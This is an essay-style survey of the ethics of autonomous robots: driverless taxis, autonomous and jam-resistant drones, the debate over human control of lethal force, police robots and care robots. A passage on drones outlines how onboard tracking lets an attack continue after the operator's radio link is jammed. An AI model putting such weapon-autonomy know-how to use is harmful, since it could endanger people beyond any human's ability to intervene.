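# Autonomous robots without direct human oversight: the ethical questions raised by civil and military use

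## What an autonomous robot is and where such machines now work

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each one. The driverless taxi is the most familiar civil example. Driverless trucks, delivery robots and some factory and household machines are also autonomous robots when they work this way. So are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them.

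The ethics of autonomous robots concerns what they may decide and who is responsible for the results. Civil and military robots raise many of the same difficulties, although the stakes and the law differ greatly. In both cases, someone starts the machine without knowing exactly what it will encounter, and the machine then acts on a pedestrian or a soldier in a way that no person chose at that moment.

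### Autonomy, automation and remote control

Unlike other computer systems, robots have bodies. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) describes them as physical machines that sense their surroundings through sensors and exert force on them through actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel. On this account, a car or a plane can be a robot, and very few robots look like people.

Many robots are not autonomous. Müller notes that the typical industrial robot follows a completely defined script with hardly any sensing. A welding arm of this sort is automated rather than autonomous, since it makes the same movements whether or not there is a car body in front of it. A remotely controlled robot may respond very flexibly to its surroundings, but the flexibility comes from the operator. Humanoid robots can look autonomous when they are not, because their makers sometimes have a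 remote operator control them during demonstrations or for chores that the software cannot yet manage.

A machine can also be autonomous in only some of its functions. A drone may hold its own height and heading while a person picks every target. For weapons, the functions that matter are targeting and attack, which Katja Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls the essential and divisive feature of the class. States have no common definition of autonomous weapons. The weapons don't need artificial intelligence either. Creutz cites Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack, to show that a predefined sequence of actions can be enough.

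Perimeter shows how blurred the boundary with automation is. A thermostat also senses and acts, but a driverless taxi has to tell apart far more situations, and its designers could not list the right response to each in advance. A machine "chooses" only in the sense that its program computes one output where it could have computed another. Whether anything like thought goes on inside is a separate question, which Müller leaves open when he discusses how people use these systems.

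### From sensor to action in a driverless taxi

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published the following description of how its cars work.

Before its cars carry passengers in a new area, Waymo maps the streets down to lane markers, kerbs and stop signs. The onboard computer compares that map with live sensor data to work out exactly where the car is, since satellite positioning can drop out. The car uses several kinds of sensor because each misses something. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of nearby objects. Cameras pick up what lidar cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light. Radar measures distance and speed, even in rain and fog.

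A neural network then turns these readings into a path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the stages. A fast component fuses the camera, lidar and radar data into objects with positions and labels. A slower one, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, handles scenes that need interpretation. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. A third component uses both results to predict what other road users will do and to generate possible trajectories.

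Before the car follows a trajectory, a separate layer checks the trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it risks a collision. The steering, brakes and motor act only after this check, and then the cycle starts again. If the main computer fails, a second one stops the car.

Waymo calls the checking layer a hard backstop. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo also describes it as an AI-based system that draws on reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards and penalties. So the limits may be written rules, but the judgement about whether a path will break them seems at least partly learned. In an ordinary trip, the passenger picks the destination and engineers have set the limits, but no person chooses which gap in the traffic the car takes.

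### A drone that loses its radio link

Operators fly many small attack drones by remote control, watching video from an onboard camera. This depends on a radio link, which is easy to jam. The operator's signal weakens with distance, so a jammer near the target can overpower it with noise on the same frequencies. Hills and buildings also block the signal, particularly in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone drops low.

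One remedy is to give the drone enough software to finish the attack by itself. In rough outline, the simpler form begins when the operator marks a vehicle on the screen. The onboard computer stores the appearance of the marked patch and searches nearby for the best match in each new camera frame. The software then steers toward the match, turning the drone left if the match is left of centre and down if it is low in the picture. Repeating this keeps the target centred as the drone closes in. The tracking and steering don't need the radio, so the drone continues its attack even if the link fails and the operator loses the picture.

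In a more ambitious version, the operator sends the drone to an area without marking a target. A trained network searches the camera image for anything that resembles, say, a tank, and the drone attacks when the resemblance passes a set threshold. Only this version clearly fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, because in the simpler one a person selects the target. The simpler version is still troubling because nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost, even if the software switches from the marked truck to a similar one beside it or a civilian walks up to the right truck.

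Creutz lists the ability to act where jamming or difficult terrain cuts communications among the advantages claimed by states developing autonomous weapons. Jamming the control link can defeat a remotely piloted drone but not one that operates without the link, so autonomy becomes more useful as jamming improves. Without that link, however, a person cannot intervene. A drone can also avoid radio jamming by trailing a thin optical fibre, though this adds some weight and reduces its range. Each fibre-controlled drone still needs an operator, and the states developing autonomous weapons also want to free up manpower.

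### Written rules, trained networks and distribution shift

When a robot follows written rules, a programmer has specified a response to each condition, such as stopping at the line if the light is red. A long program can behave in ways its programmer did not expect, but someone can read the code and trace the reason. A trained network contains no such rules. Engineers supply a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples well enough. Müller writes that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the system has used. For example, a network that recognises tanks in its training photographs might be responding to the muddy ground around them.

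Waymo now relies much less on rules and more on training. The industry used to rely on separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. Waymo now prefers a few large models because it believes data should determine what is relevant. It does not use a single network to turn raw camera pixels into steering commands, because it is hard to understand how such a system reaches its decisions.

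Müller adds that the patterns in a learning system change when new data or feedback comes in. Companies do develop their systems this way, but a machine need not keep learning while in use. In Waymo's account, an evaluation program flags poor driving in the records of real trips, engineers use these events to generate better alternatives and retrain the model, and the new version reaches the cars only after simulator tests and a safety review. Each car therefore runs a model that was frozen and tested before release, though next month's model may drive differently. A robot that kept adjusting itself in use would be harder to vouch for, since its test results would describe an earlier version. Philosophers who worry that nobody can fairly take the blame for a learning machine have often had this kind of robot in mind.

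Fixing the model does not make its behaviour easy to foresee. The difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Suppose that tests on situations like those in training give an error rate *e*, and that a fraction *q* of the situations in actual use are unlike anything in training, with an unknown error rate *u*. The error rate in use is then

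(1 − *q*) × *e* + *q* × *u*.

As an illustration, if *e*, the failure rate on ordinary cases, is 0.1% and *q*, the share of strange cases, is 1%, a system that handles every strange case correctly has an overall failure rate of about 0.1%. A system that fails at all of them has a rate of about 1.1%, eleven times as high. The original tests contain no strange cases, so they cannot distinguish between the two systems, and in practice nobody knows *q* either.

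A large fleet also meets rare events often. In February 2026 Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week, so an event that occurs once in a million miles would have occurred about four times a week. In a post on its World Model, a system that generates artificial driving scenes, Waymo (2026) describes simulating such situations before the cars meet them on public roads. This surely helps, but it covers only the situations that a person or program managed to generate. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate and that a physical machine has no refresh button.

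Autonomous weapons are harder to prepare for unfamiliar situations than autonomous taxis. A taxi company can collect the records of every unusual encounter and retrain its system on them, but a drone that explodes on its target while its link is jammed may send back no data about what it hit. Opponents also have a reason to use decoys or camouflage to make the scene look different from the training data.

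### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe the human role in terms of a loop, the machine's cycle of sensing, choosing and acting. A person is in the loop if the machine needs their approval for each action, and on the loop if they watch the machine and can stop it. People are out of the loop when nobody can intervene in time.

Whether a person is in or on the loop depends on timing. The drone that finishes an attack on a marked target has a person in the loop when the operator selects the target but not a few seconds later, so a single label for the whole weapon would mislead. Somebody with a stop button is on the loop only if they have time to press it after noticing a problem and before the harm occurs.

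Driverless taxis fit the scheme awkwardly. Waymo reported in *Advice Not Control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. According to Waymo, these staff do not watch the cars continuously but answer specific requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their advice. The company puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers some four metres during a round trip at the American figure and more than six and a half at the foreign one, before the person has reacted. Remote staff are therefore out of the loop when a child runs into the road, but the system can consult them about a confusing set of traffic cones, a role that does not quite match any of the usual positions. A small American team, the Event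 Response Team, has more power. Waymo said in a statement carried by The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that only this team could move a stopped vehicle.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman (2026) disputes the company's description. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that the car and its remote staff should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. US Senator Markey's office questioned seven operators (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox), and all of them said their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The senator's staff think that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

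Koopman is right that the cars are not self-sufficient, but "driver" seems too strong a word for someone who mostly answers questions. A taxi can be autonomous in the sense defined above, with nobody directing each action, and still need human help when it runs into problems.

### Where the machines work now

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that by March 2026 the company claimed 500,000 paid rides a week in ten markets, twice as many as less than a year before. Launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought Waymo to 14 cities, and Infobae put the number at 15 at the end of October. Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver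 through June 2026.

Those are largely the company's figures. The figures for California are firmer, because operators there have to report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Ben Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the third-quarter data to report that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier. But rides over the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous one, after a weak July and August that coincided with a pause in freeway driving. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger.

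The filing also shows how often the cars need help. Remote staff dealt with 161,824 stops in the quarter, or about 4 for every 100 rides. Over 33.3 million miles, that was about one stop every 206 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana predicted in February that the company would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal, 2026). If the rate of stops per mile stays flat, the remote staff's workload will grow with the miles driven.

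Waymo is still a small business. The Alphabet division that contains it brought in about 0.29% of the group's revenue in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion. Waymo is nevertheless preparing to open in London, Munich, Tokyo and Singapore, so more governments will soon have to deal with its driverless cars.

### What is known about autonomous weapons in use

No regulator publishes quarterly data on weapons, but the broad direction is fairly clear. Creutz describes Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds, and writes that the war in Ukraine makes it increasingly evident that human oversight is decreasing in some weapon systems now in use. But she says it remains unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has ever killed anyone on a battlefield. In a November 2026 report on treaty talks, which were extended for two years, the Turkish outlet A News also noted that public information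 does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

The case that writers cite most often took place in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts reported the next year that Turkish-made STM Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, and it described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not trace any death to a drone working in that mode, though some news coverage reported the episode as the first killing by an autonomous robot. In 2026 Creutz still calls the episode "alleged". She mentions it alongside Lavender, an AI-assisted system that Israel used against suspected members of Hamas. Lavender raises a different doubt because it is chiefly software for identifying people, and how autonomous its use was depends largely on what officers did with its output. Creutz adds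 that states and manufacturers seem unwilling to say whether either case counts as the use of a fully autonomous weapon.

Outsiders can rarely settle such questions by looking at the wreckage. A strike steered by a remote pilot may leave the same crater as one steered by onboard software, and the army or the manufacturer holds the records that would distinguish them. Manufacturers have reason to advertise autonomy, armies facing legal scrutiny have reason to play it down, and campaigners for a ban have reason to treat the capability as already in use. Hardware is easier to confirm. China presented a robot dog with a machine gun in 2024, and its Jiutian, a large drone that carries a swarm of smaller ones, made its first successful flight in December 2025. Neither event shows what the machine could select and attack by itself. Creutz also cites a 2024 *Newsweek* article in which some experts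 claim that China is developing autonomous weapons four or five times as fast as the United States. It is unclear what that ratio would measure, and the claim deserves little weight.

### Sharkey's warning of 2008

*The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (Sharkey, 2008), a two-page article published in *Science* in December 2008, anticipated much of the later dispute. It warned about robots that look after children and old people and about robots that carry weapons. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, saw both as products of the same trend, in which service robots were getting cheaper and more mobile. He cited an estimate of about 5.5 million service robots for 2008, compared with a million industrial robots in operation.

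Companies in Japan and South Korea developed child-minding robots that could play games, recognise speech and send an alert when a child wandered out of range. Sharkey worried that because these robots would keep children physically safe, parents might leave a child with one for many hours a day, or even for days. Nobody knew how this would affect the child, and nobody could run an experiment to find out. The nearest evidence came from infant monkeys, which developed severe social dysfunction when they could attach themselves only to inanimate surrogates. This is weak evidence about children who also have parents, and Sharkey offered it only as an indication. Robots that help old people with feeding and bathing can keep them independent at home, but Sharkey worried that others might then stop visiting them.

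Coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had deployed more than 5,000 mobile robots, most of them for surveillance or bomb disposal. Every armed system then had a human in the loop to decide when to use lethal force. Sharkey expected this to change because the American armed services wanted one soldier to direct many robots. One soldier cannot control several at once, so the robots would have to do more of the work themselves.

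He objected that no computer system could tell combatants from innocent people at close quarters. A program needs a clear definition of a noncombatant, and the law does not supply one, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. He thought the sensors of the day would be inadequate even with a definition, especially in urban fighting, where experienced troops also struggle to tell the two apart.

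Much of the military warning concerns what machines could not do in 2008, so better sensors and recognition would weaken it, although they would not supply the missing definition. The warning about care gets stronger as robots improve, because a more reliable minder makes it easier for a parent to stay away. In the article, Sharkey asked for public and international discussion, and for policy guidelines on safe and ethical use, before industry and busy parents settled the matter themselves. He did not call for a ban on either kind of machine.

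## The case that some decisions must never be left to machines

Noel Sharkey's 2008 warning about armed robots rested largely on the limits of computers at the time. Other critics would object even to a machine that never chose a wrong target. In their view, a person must decide whether another person dies, however good the sensors and software become. Philosophers call this objection deontological, meaning that it concerns what people owe one another and holds even if letting machines decide would lead to fewer deaths.

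The best-known statement of this view comes from Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, he told the Human Rights Council that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), a coalition of organisations that wants a ban on such robots, noted that he called the question overriding. If it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill someone, no level of technical competence can make it right.

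### Dignity and the worth of a life

The argument from dignity runs roughly as follows:

1. Every human life has a worth that anyone must take into account before deliberately ending it.
2. Taking it into account requires some understanding of what a person loses by dying.
3. A machine has no such understanding.
4. So a machine that selects and kills someone ends a life without regard to its worth, and this violates the person's dignity.

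Heyns wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality", which suggests that something that cannot die cannot judge what is lost when someone dies. According to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, he also told the Council that taking any life deserves at least some deliberation. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that these machines cannot understand or respect the value of a life because they are not living beings.

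The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that everyone has a duty, in peace and war, not to delegate to a machine the authority to start using lethal force on its own. He also finds an implicit requirement for human judgement in two principles of international humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight and whom they may harm. The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, and the principle of proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This legal argument seems weaker than the moral one, because drafters who knew only human soldiers would naturally write as if people made the decisions. Their wording does not show what they would have thought of a machine that made those decisions well.

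Artillery is an obvious difficulty for the argument from dignity. A gun crew fires at a map reference several miles away, and the shell kills whoever is standing there. The crew never sees the dead or considers what their lives were worth. Birnbacher (2016) presses this comparison in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, and it is hard to see why death by shellfire should be more dignified than death by an autonomous weapon. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, goes further. Quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, he denies that any tradition gives enemies "the right to die a dignified death in war". There is even an argument from dignity in favour of the machines. Imprecise weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly and without medical care, and *Human dignity and autonomous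 robotics* (2024) raises the possibility that a weapon precise enough to kill at once would be an improvement.

Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that it concerns how someone reached the decision to kill, not the manner of death. An artillery officer has at least judged that a particular crossroads is worth shelling at a particular hour, whereas nobody makes so specific a judgement when an autonomous weapon searches an area for targets. This is a fair answer, but it makes the difference one of degree rather than kind. Heyns (2017) himself accepts that people remain in the wider decision-making loop, since someone activates the weapon, while the computer plays a significant role in choosing the target and the moment. An officer who sends the weapon to a small patch of desert for ten minutes may have made a more specific judgement than one who orders an evening's bombardment of a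 town.

Another answer is that shelling is dehumanising too, but autonomy makes things worse. In *Crimes of dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their victims, because killing becomes a routine that someone else has authorised. This is partly a prediction about how soldiers will behave, so evidence could count against it.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer recommend that campaigners rely on dignity because better technology cannot remove that objection, whereas it might remove complaints about poor target recognition. They are right that the dignity argument would survive technical progress, but it may still be a bad argument.

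### Killing for the right reasons

Suppose that a man hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. A neighbouring state, populated mostly by that group, invades his country. He joins the army, kills only enemy soldiers and obeys every rule of war, but he does it all out of hatred. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think that something is wrong with what he does even though his side is defending itself and his targets are lawful. From this they build an argument against autonomous weapons:

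1. Killing in war is fully justified only if the killer acts for the right reasons, such as protecting others from attack.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to treat a fact as counting in favour of an act.
3. Machines have neither.
4. So something is wrong with every killing that a machine decides on, including those with lawful targets and good results.

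Purves and colleagues compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier, who may follow the rules but feels no moral reason to. They point out that tolerating the few sociopaths an army cannot screen out is very different from a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. They also argue that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules, but the argument from reasons does not depend on this claim.

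Two of the three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, later accepted a weakness in this argument. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, they acknowledge that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. Garry Young uses this point to argue for the machines in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022). He compares them with ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, and prefers a weapon that cannot act for the wrong ones. He thinks only ideal soldiers would be preferable on the strength of their reasons alone.

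The sociopath is the natural reply to Young, because he need not hate anyone and most people would still not want him in the army. But they may be afraid of what he will do next. Readers are supposed to assume that he will always behave, which is hard to keep in mind when they consider how they feel about him.

A commander's reasons might also fill the gap, just as a soldier's reasons do when he fires a rifle. If a commander launches an autonomous weapon to stop an armoured column from reaching a town, there seems to be a perfectly good reason for the killing. Michael Robillard argues along these lines in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. He finds it incoherent to claim that the weapon makes real decisions but is not an agent, and he traces its supposed decisions back to people. Wood and Rebera (2026) likewise argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled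 Systems* that machines execute processes and don't decide or choose anything.

A defender of the argument can reply that the commander's reason explains why the weapon was deployed but not why it killed one person rather than another. Purves and colleagues apply this thought to landmines, with an odd result. Their objection does not apply to an ordinary mine, which selects no one, but it does apply to a mine with sensors and software that let it spare civilians, because that mine selects its victims without having a reason of its own. They accept this, and add that the lives such a mine saved would count in its favour and might outweigh the objection.

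The commander's reason is probably enough when it applies to every target. Each tank in the column threatens the town, and the commander knows this before the launch. That reason covers much less when the weapon has to pick out fighters in a village, where the case for killing one person may not apply to the next. Wood and Rebera add that a system may correctly identify a lawful target and still miss a reason to spare him. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* contains several memoirs of soldiers who could lawfully have fired and had no orders not to, but held their fire because the enemy in their sights was bathing or lighting a cigarette.

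### Respect between enemies

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, starts from the relation between the two sides. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), draws on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*, which traces the rules of war to a duty of respect. His argument has these steps:

1. Even in war, whatever one person deliberately does to another must treat the other as a person.
2. Those who attack do this by acknowledging the facts that make someone a legitimate target, and by accepting that he might have turned out not to be one.
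3. When an autonomous weapon picks the target, nobody does this.
4. So the relation that makes killing in war permissible is missing.

Sparrow himself raises the main objection, which is that the robot may be only a tool, in which case the relation holds between the target and the officer who launched it. The officer doesn't know whom the robot will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Anyone who thinks that respect is possible with those weapons needs to explain why it is impossible with a robot. Sparrow answers that the more supporters praise a weapon for making complex decisions without human help, the harder it becomes to believe that it merely carries out its user's intentions. He does not think this settles the matter, and he allows that at least some of the weapons in early development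 are only tools.

He therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet nearly everyone regards it as a crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on shared custom. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone has a similar meaning, and cites public hostility to the idea as evidence. On this account the officer does have a relation to the target, but one of disrespect. Sparrow admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than their critics might like, but he thinks it is still strong enough to justify a treaty.

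Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow in their own *Robots and Respect* (2016), calling the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. With Skerker, they later added that the weapons people regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, and that autonomous weapons need not be. They also question Sparrow's reading of Nagel, who they think cares mainly about why the victim is a target. In their view, targeting a man because he took up arms respects him in a way that targeting him because of his ethnicity does not, and a sophisticated machine could observe that difference.

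Skerker and colleagues nevertheless share Sparrow's conclusion that these weapons disrespect their targets, and they base it on what they call a martial contract. Soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by the other side's soldiers, and in return gain permission to attack them. Only someone capable of bearing duties can hold that permission, and bearing duties requires appreciating what lives and rights are worth. Machines lack this appreciation, so no soldier can have given up the right not to be attacked by them, and a commander cannot pass the permission to them. Similarly, a client who lets an accountant see her papers has not agreed to let him send them to another firm, and an executive cannot delegate a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

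This version clearly improves on Sparrow's because it doesn't depend on what people currently find repugnant. But it holds only if the machine, not the commander, does the targeting, which is false if the tool objection is right. The terms of the contract are also open to question. Nobody signs it, and Skerker and colleagues justify it partly by its benefits to both sides, such as protection from needless violence. If machines caused less needless violence than soldiers, both sides would have reason to want terms that allowed machines.

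### Public opinion and the Holy See

Sparrow's appeal to convention makes opinion polls matter more than they usually do in moral philosophy. The survey he relied on was several years old when the war in Ukraine made attack drones familiar, and the larger one that campaigners often cite was also done before then. For the larger survey, Ipsos questioned about 19,000 people in 28 countries in late 2020 and early 2021, on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos told them that lethal autonomous weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones whose targets people select, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Some 61% were opposed and 21% in favour. About two-thirds of the opponents agreed that letting machines kill would cross a moral line.

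The wording left out what the weapons might achieve and who else might have them. This matters because in survey experiments with Americans, published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support rose when respondents heard that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. The hostility is real, but it seems to weaken under the kinds of pressure a war would bring, and it is probably not as firm as the rule against mutilating corpses.

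The Holy See reaches a similar conclusion. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and urged them to work towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, adds that such weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. Catholic teaching holds that a person's worth comes from God, so a change in public opinion could not weaken this objection as it could Sparrow's. But the comparison with artillery is as much a problem for the Church as for Heyns, because Church teaching does not forbid all bombardment.

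### A machine that kills fewer civilians

Suppose an army must take a town, and its troops would probably kill thirty civilians while autonomous weapons would probably kill twenty. If killing by machine is wrong in the overriding sense Heyns had in mind, the army must send the troops. Ten more civilians would then probably die so that a human makes each decision to kill, and they probably would not feel that this served their dignity.

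Most of the philosophers discussed here do not go that far. Purves and colleagues describe their objection as strong but say other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the machines were significantly better than soldiers at avoiding moral or practical mistakes. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether duties or consequences should take priority. Jenkins and Purves argue that if it would be permissible to send soldiers, sending machines that would kill fewer civilians is consistent with the ordinary idea of respect.

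Sparrow argues that an army that deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy soldiers cannot excuse itself by pointing out that others kill three. He thinks it reasonable to expect perfect compliance from human soldiers, even though they seldom achieve it, because they have the power and the freedom to comply. He also rejects the suggestion that civilians might consent to the use of robots, because people who must choose between a robot and a frightened, badly trained soldier are choosing under threat, and their preference does not justify using either.

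These are good points about deliberate and negligent killing, but they don't settle the case of an army that tests its weapons thoroughly, uses them carefully and still kills some civilians by accident, as careful armies do now. Some defences of the machines also don't depend on the number of lives saved. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue within the framework of individual rights that critics such as Sparrow use, and conclude that some killer robots would be permissible because they could share out the risks of war fairly.

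### The Red Cross proposal

Leonard Kahn points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) that most writers on dignity argue that these weapons violate it, that using them is therefore wrong, and that the law should therefore ban them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a ban that does not depend on every step of this argument. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) comments on a draft text for states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which they discuss autonomous weapons.

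The ICRC wants states to do three things:

- keep the draft's ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires
- ban all autonomous weapons that the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers, or whose target profile otherwise represents people
- restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

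The last of these rules depends on the difference between what an object is and how it is being used. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it is a protected civilian object again once it goes back to carrying ordinary passengers. An autonomous weapon launched while the soldiers are aboard may strike after they have left, and the bus will look exactly the same. A tank doesn't change status in this way, so a weapon aimed at tanks is much less likely to destroy something that has become protected since the launch. Earlier versions of the text included this restriction, but the draft that the ICRC was commenting on had dropped it.

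The ICRC justifies the ban on targeting people mainly by the risk of breaking existing law. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Sparrow shows that this danger is hard to remove. A robot might learn to recognise a white flag, but a badly wounded man who has had no chance to surrender can look very like one lying in ambush. The ICRC also fears that the weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

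The ICRC's proposal would not satisfy everyone who objects on principle. A tank usually has people inside, and a weapon that selects the tank kills them too. If killing by machine is wrong because the machine does not understand the worth of life, it is wrong whether the weapon selects a tank or a person on foot. The proposal makes more sense if the concern is how much a commander can know in advance. Before the launch, the commander can judge that enemy tanks in a given area are lawful targets, but cannot judge this about unknown people. Some difficulty remains even with military objects. Sparrow gives the example of a ship that is holed below the waterline and needs its whole crew to keep it afloat. It is no longer a threat, but its radar or infrared profile may not have changed.

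For now this is only a proposal, and states have since extended their talks instead of agreeing to a ban.

### Police robots that use force

The argument from dignity is stronger in policing than in war. Soldiers may attack enemy soldiers because of their status, whereas police officers may use force only against a particular person who poses a particular threat. According to the ICRC's working paper, human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns as calling the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Human Rights Watch doubts that such machines could judge when force is appropriate and how much to use, and warns that fear of them could keep people away from protests.

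The comparison with artillery is also weak in policing, because the police do not shell neighbourhoods. An officer normally faces the suspect and can talk to him, wait, or decide that he is confused and not dangerous, so her reasons for acting matter here if they matter anywhere. Purves and colleagues remark that an officer's intentions matter when judging what she does, even when she is carrying out official duties.

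The cases that have caused the most public alarm, however, involve robots under human control. In July 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive carried to him by a remotely controlled robot. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in November 2022 to let the city's police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, then reversed the decision the following week after protests. A person chose the target and the moment in Dallas, and would have done so in San Francisco. The view that a machine must never decide is therefore not a reason to object to such robots, though there may be other good reasons, such as the ease of killing from a safe distance.

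The view also largely does not apply to driverless cars, because nobody deploys them to kill, though a driverless taxi may kill a pedestrian. The arguments from reasons and dignity would apply only if the car's software had to choose between two victims.

### The care of children and the old

Death is rarely at issue in care, so the military debate is relevant mainly for its idea of respect. Robert Sparrow had made a version of that argument ten years before *Robots and Respect*, in *In the hands of machines?* (2006), written with Linda Sparrow. They argued that robots cannot provide real care because they do not care about anyone. A robot pet may comfort a lonely woman, but if her comfort depends on believing that the pet is fond of her, it rests on a mistake. They considered it unethical to substitute such imitations for human company. They also worried that robots would cost old people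 visitors, two years before Noel Sharkey raised the same concern. They extended this worry to robots that only clean or fetch, since the cleaner is some old people's only visitor.

The Sparrows argue that a good life includes real relationships as well as pleasant feelings, so the woman's happiness does not show that no one is harmed. Many people would accept this for themselves and still hesitate to take the robot away from someone with dementia who has few other pleasures. The objection is more convincing as a complaint about relatives who stay away than about the robot.

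Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey raise the same worries in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010) and *Granny and the robots* (2012), but they also ask which decisions a machine should be allowed to make. Some people may find it less embarrassing to be washed by a machine they control than by a stranger. The Sharkeys are more troubled by robots that control the people in their care. It seems wrong to forbid a robot to stop a child from running into the road, but the same robot might stop the child from climbing a tree, or keep an old man indoors because he has fallen before.

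The view that some decisions belong to people is also relevant to civil robots, but it needs a different boundary from the one in war. Pulling a child out of the path of a car requires little deliberation, and a delay could be fatal. Whether an old man may go for a walk depends on how much he values it and how much risk he is willing to take, and he is entitled to argue the point with someone who can change their mind. If a robot called a carer instead of locking the door to keep him in, the decision would stay with people, but the home would have to keep a carer on duty.

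## The case for letting machines decide where they do better than people

Requiring a person to make a decision leads to worse results whenever a machine would make it better. In the example of the army that must take a town, ten more civilians probably die if the army sends troops instead of autonomous weapons. Some writers think those ten deaths matter more than whether a person or a machine made the decisions, and that whichever gets better results should decide, both in war and on the road.

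The strongest case for this starts from the people at risk:

1. People whom a decision may kill have a stronger interest in surviving it than in who makes it.
2. If a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes at a task than the people who now do it, keeping those people in charge causes deaths that the machine would have avoided.
3. Whoever keeps them in charge owes the victims a justification, and few victims would accept that at least a human being had decided.
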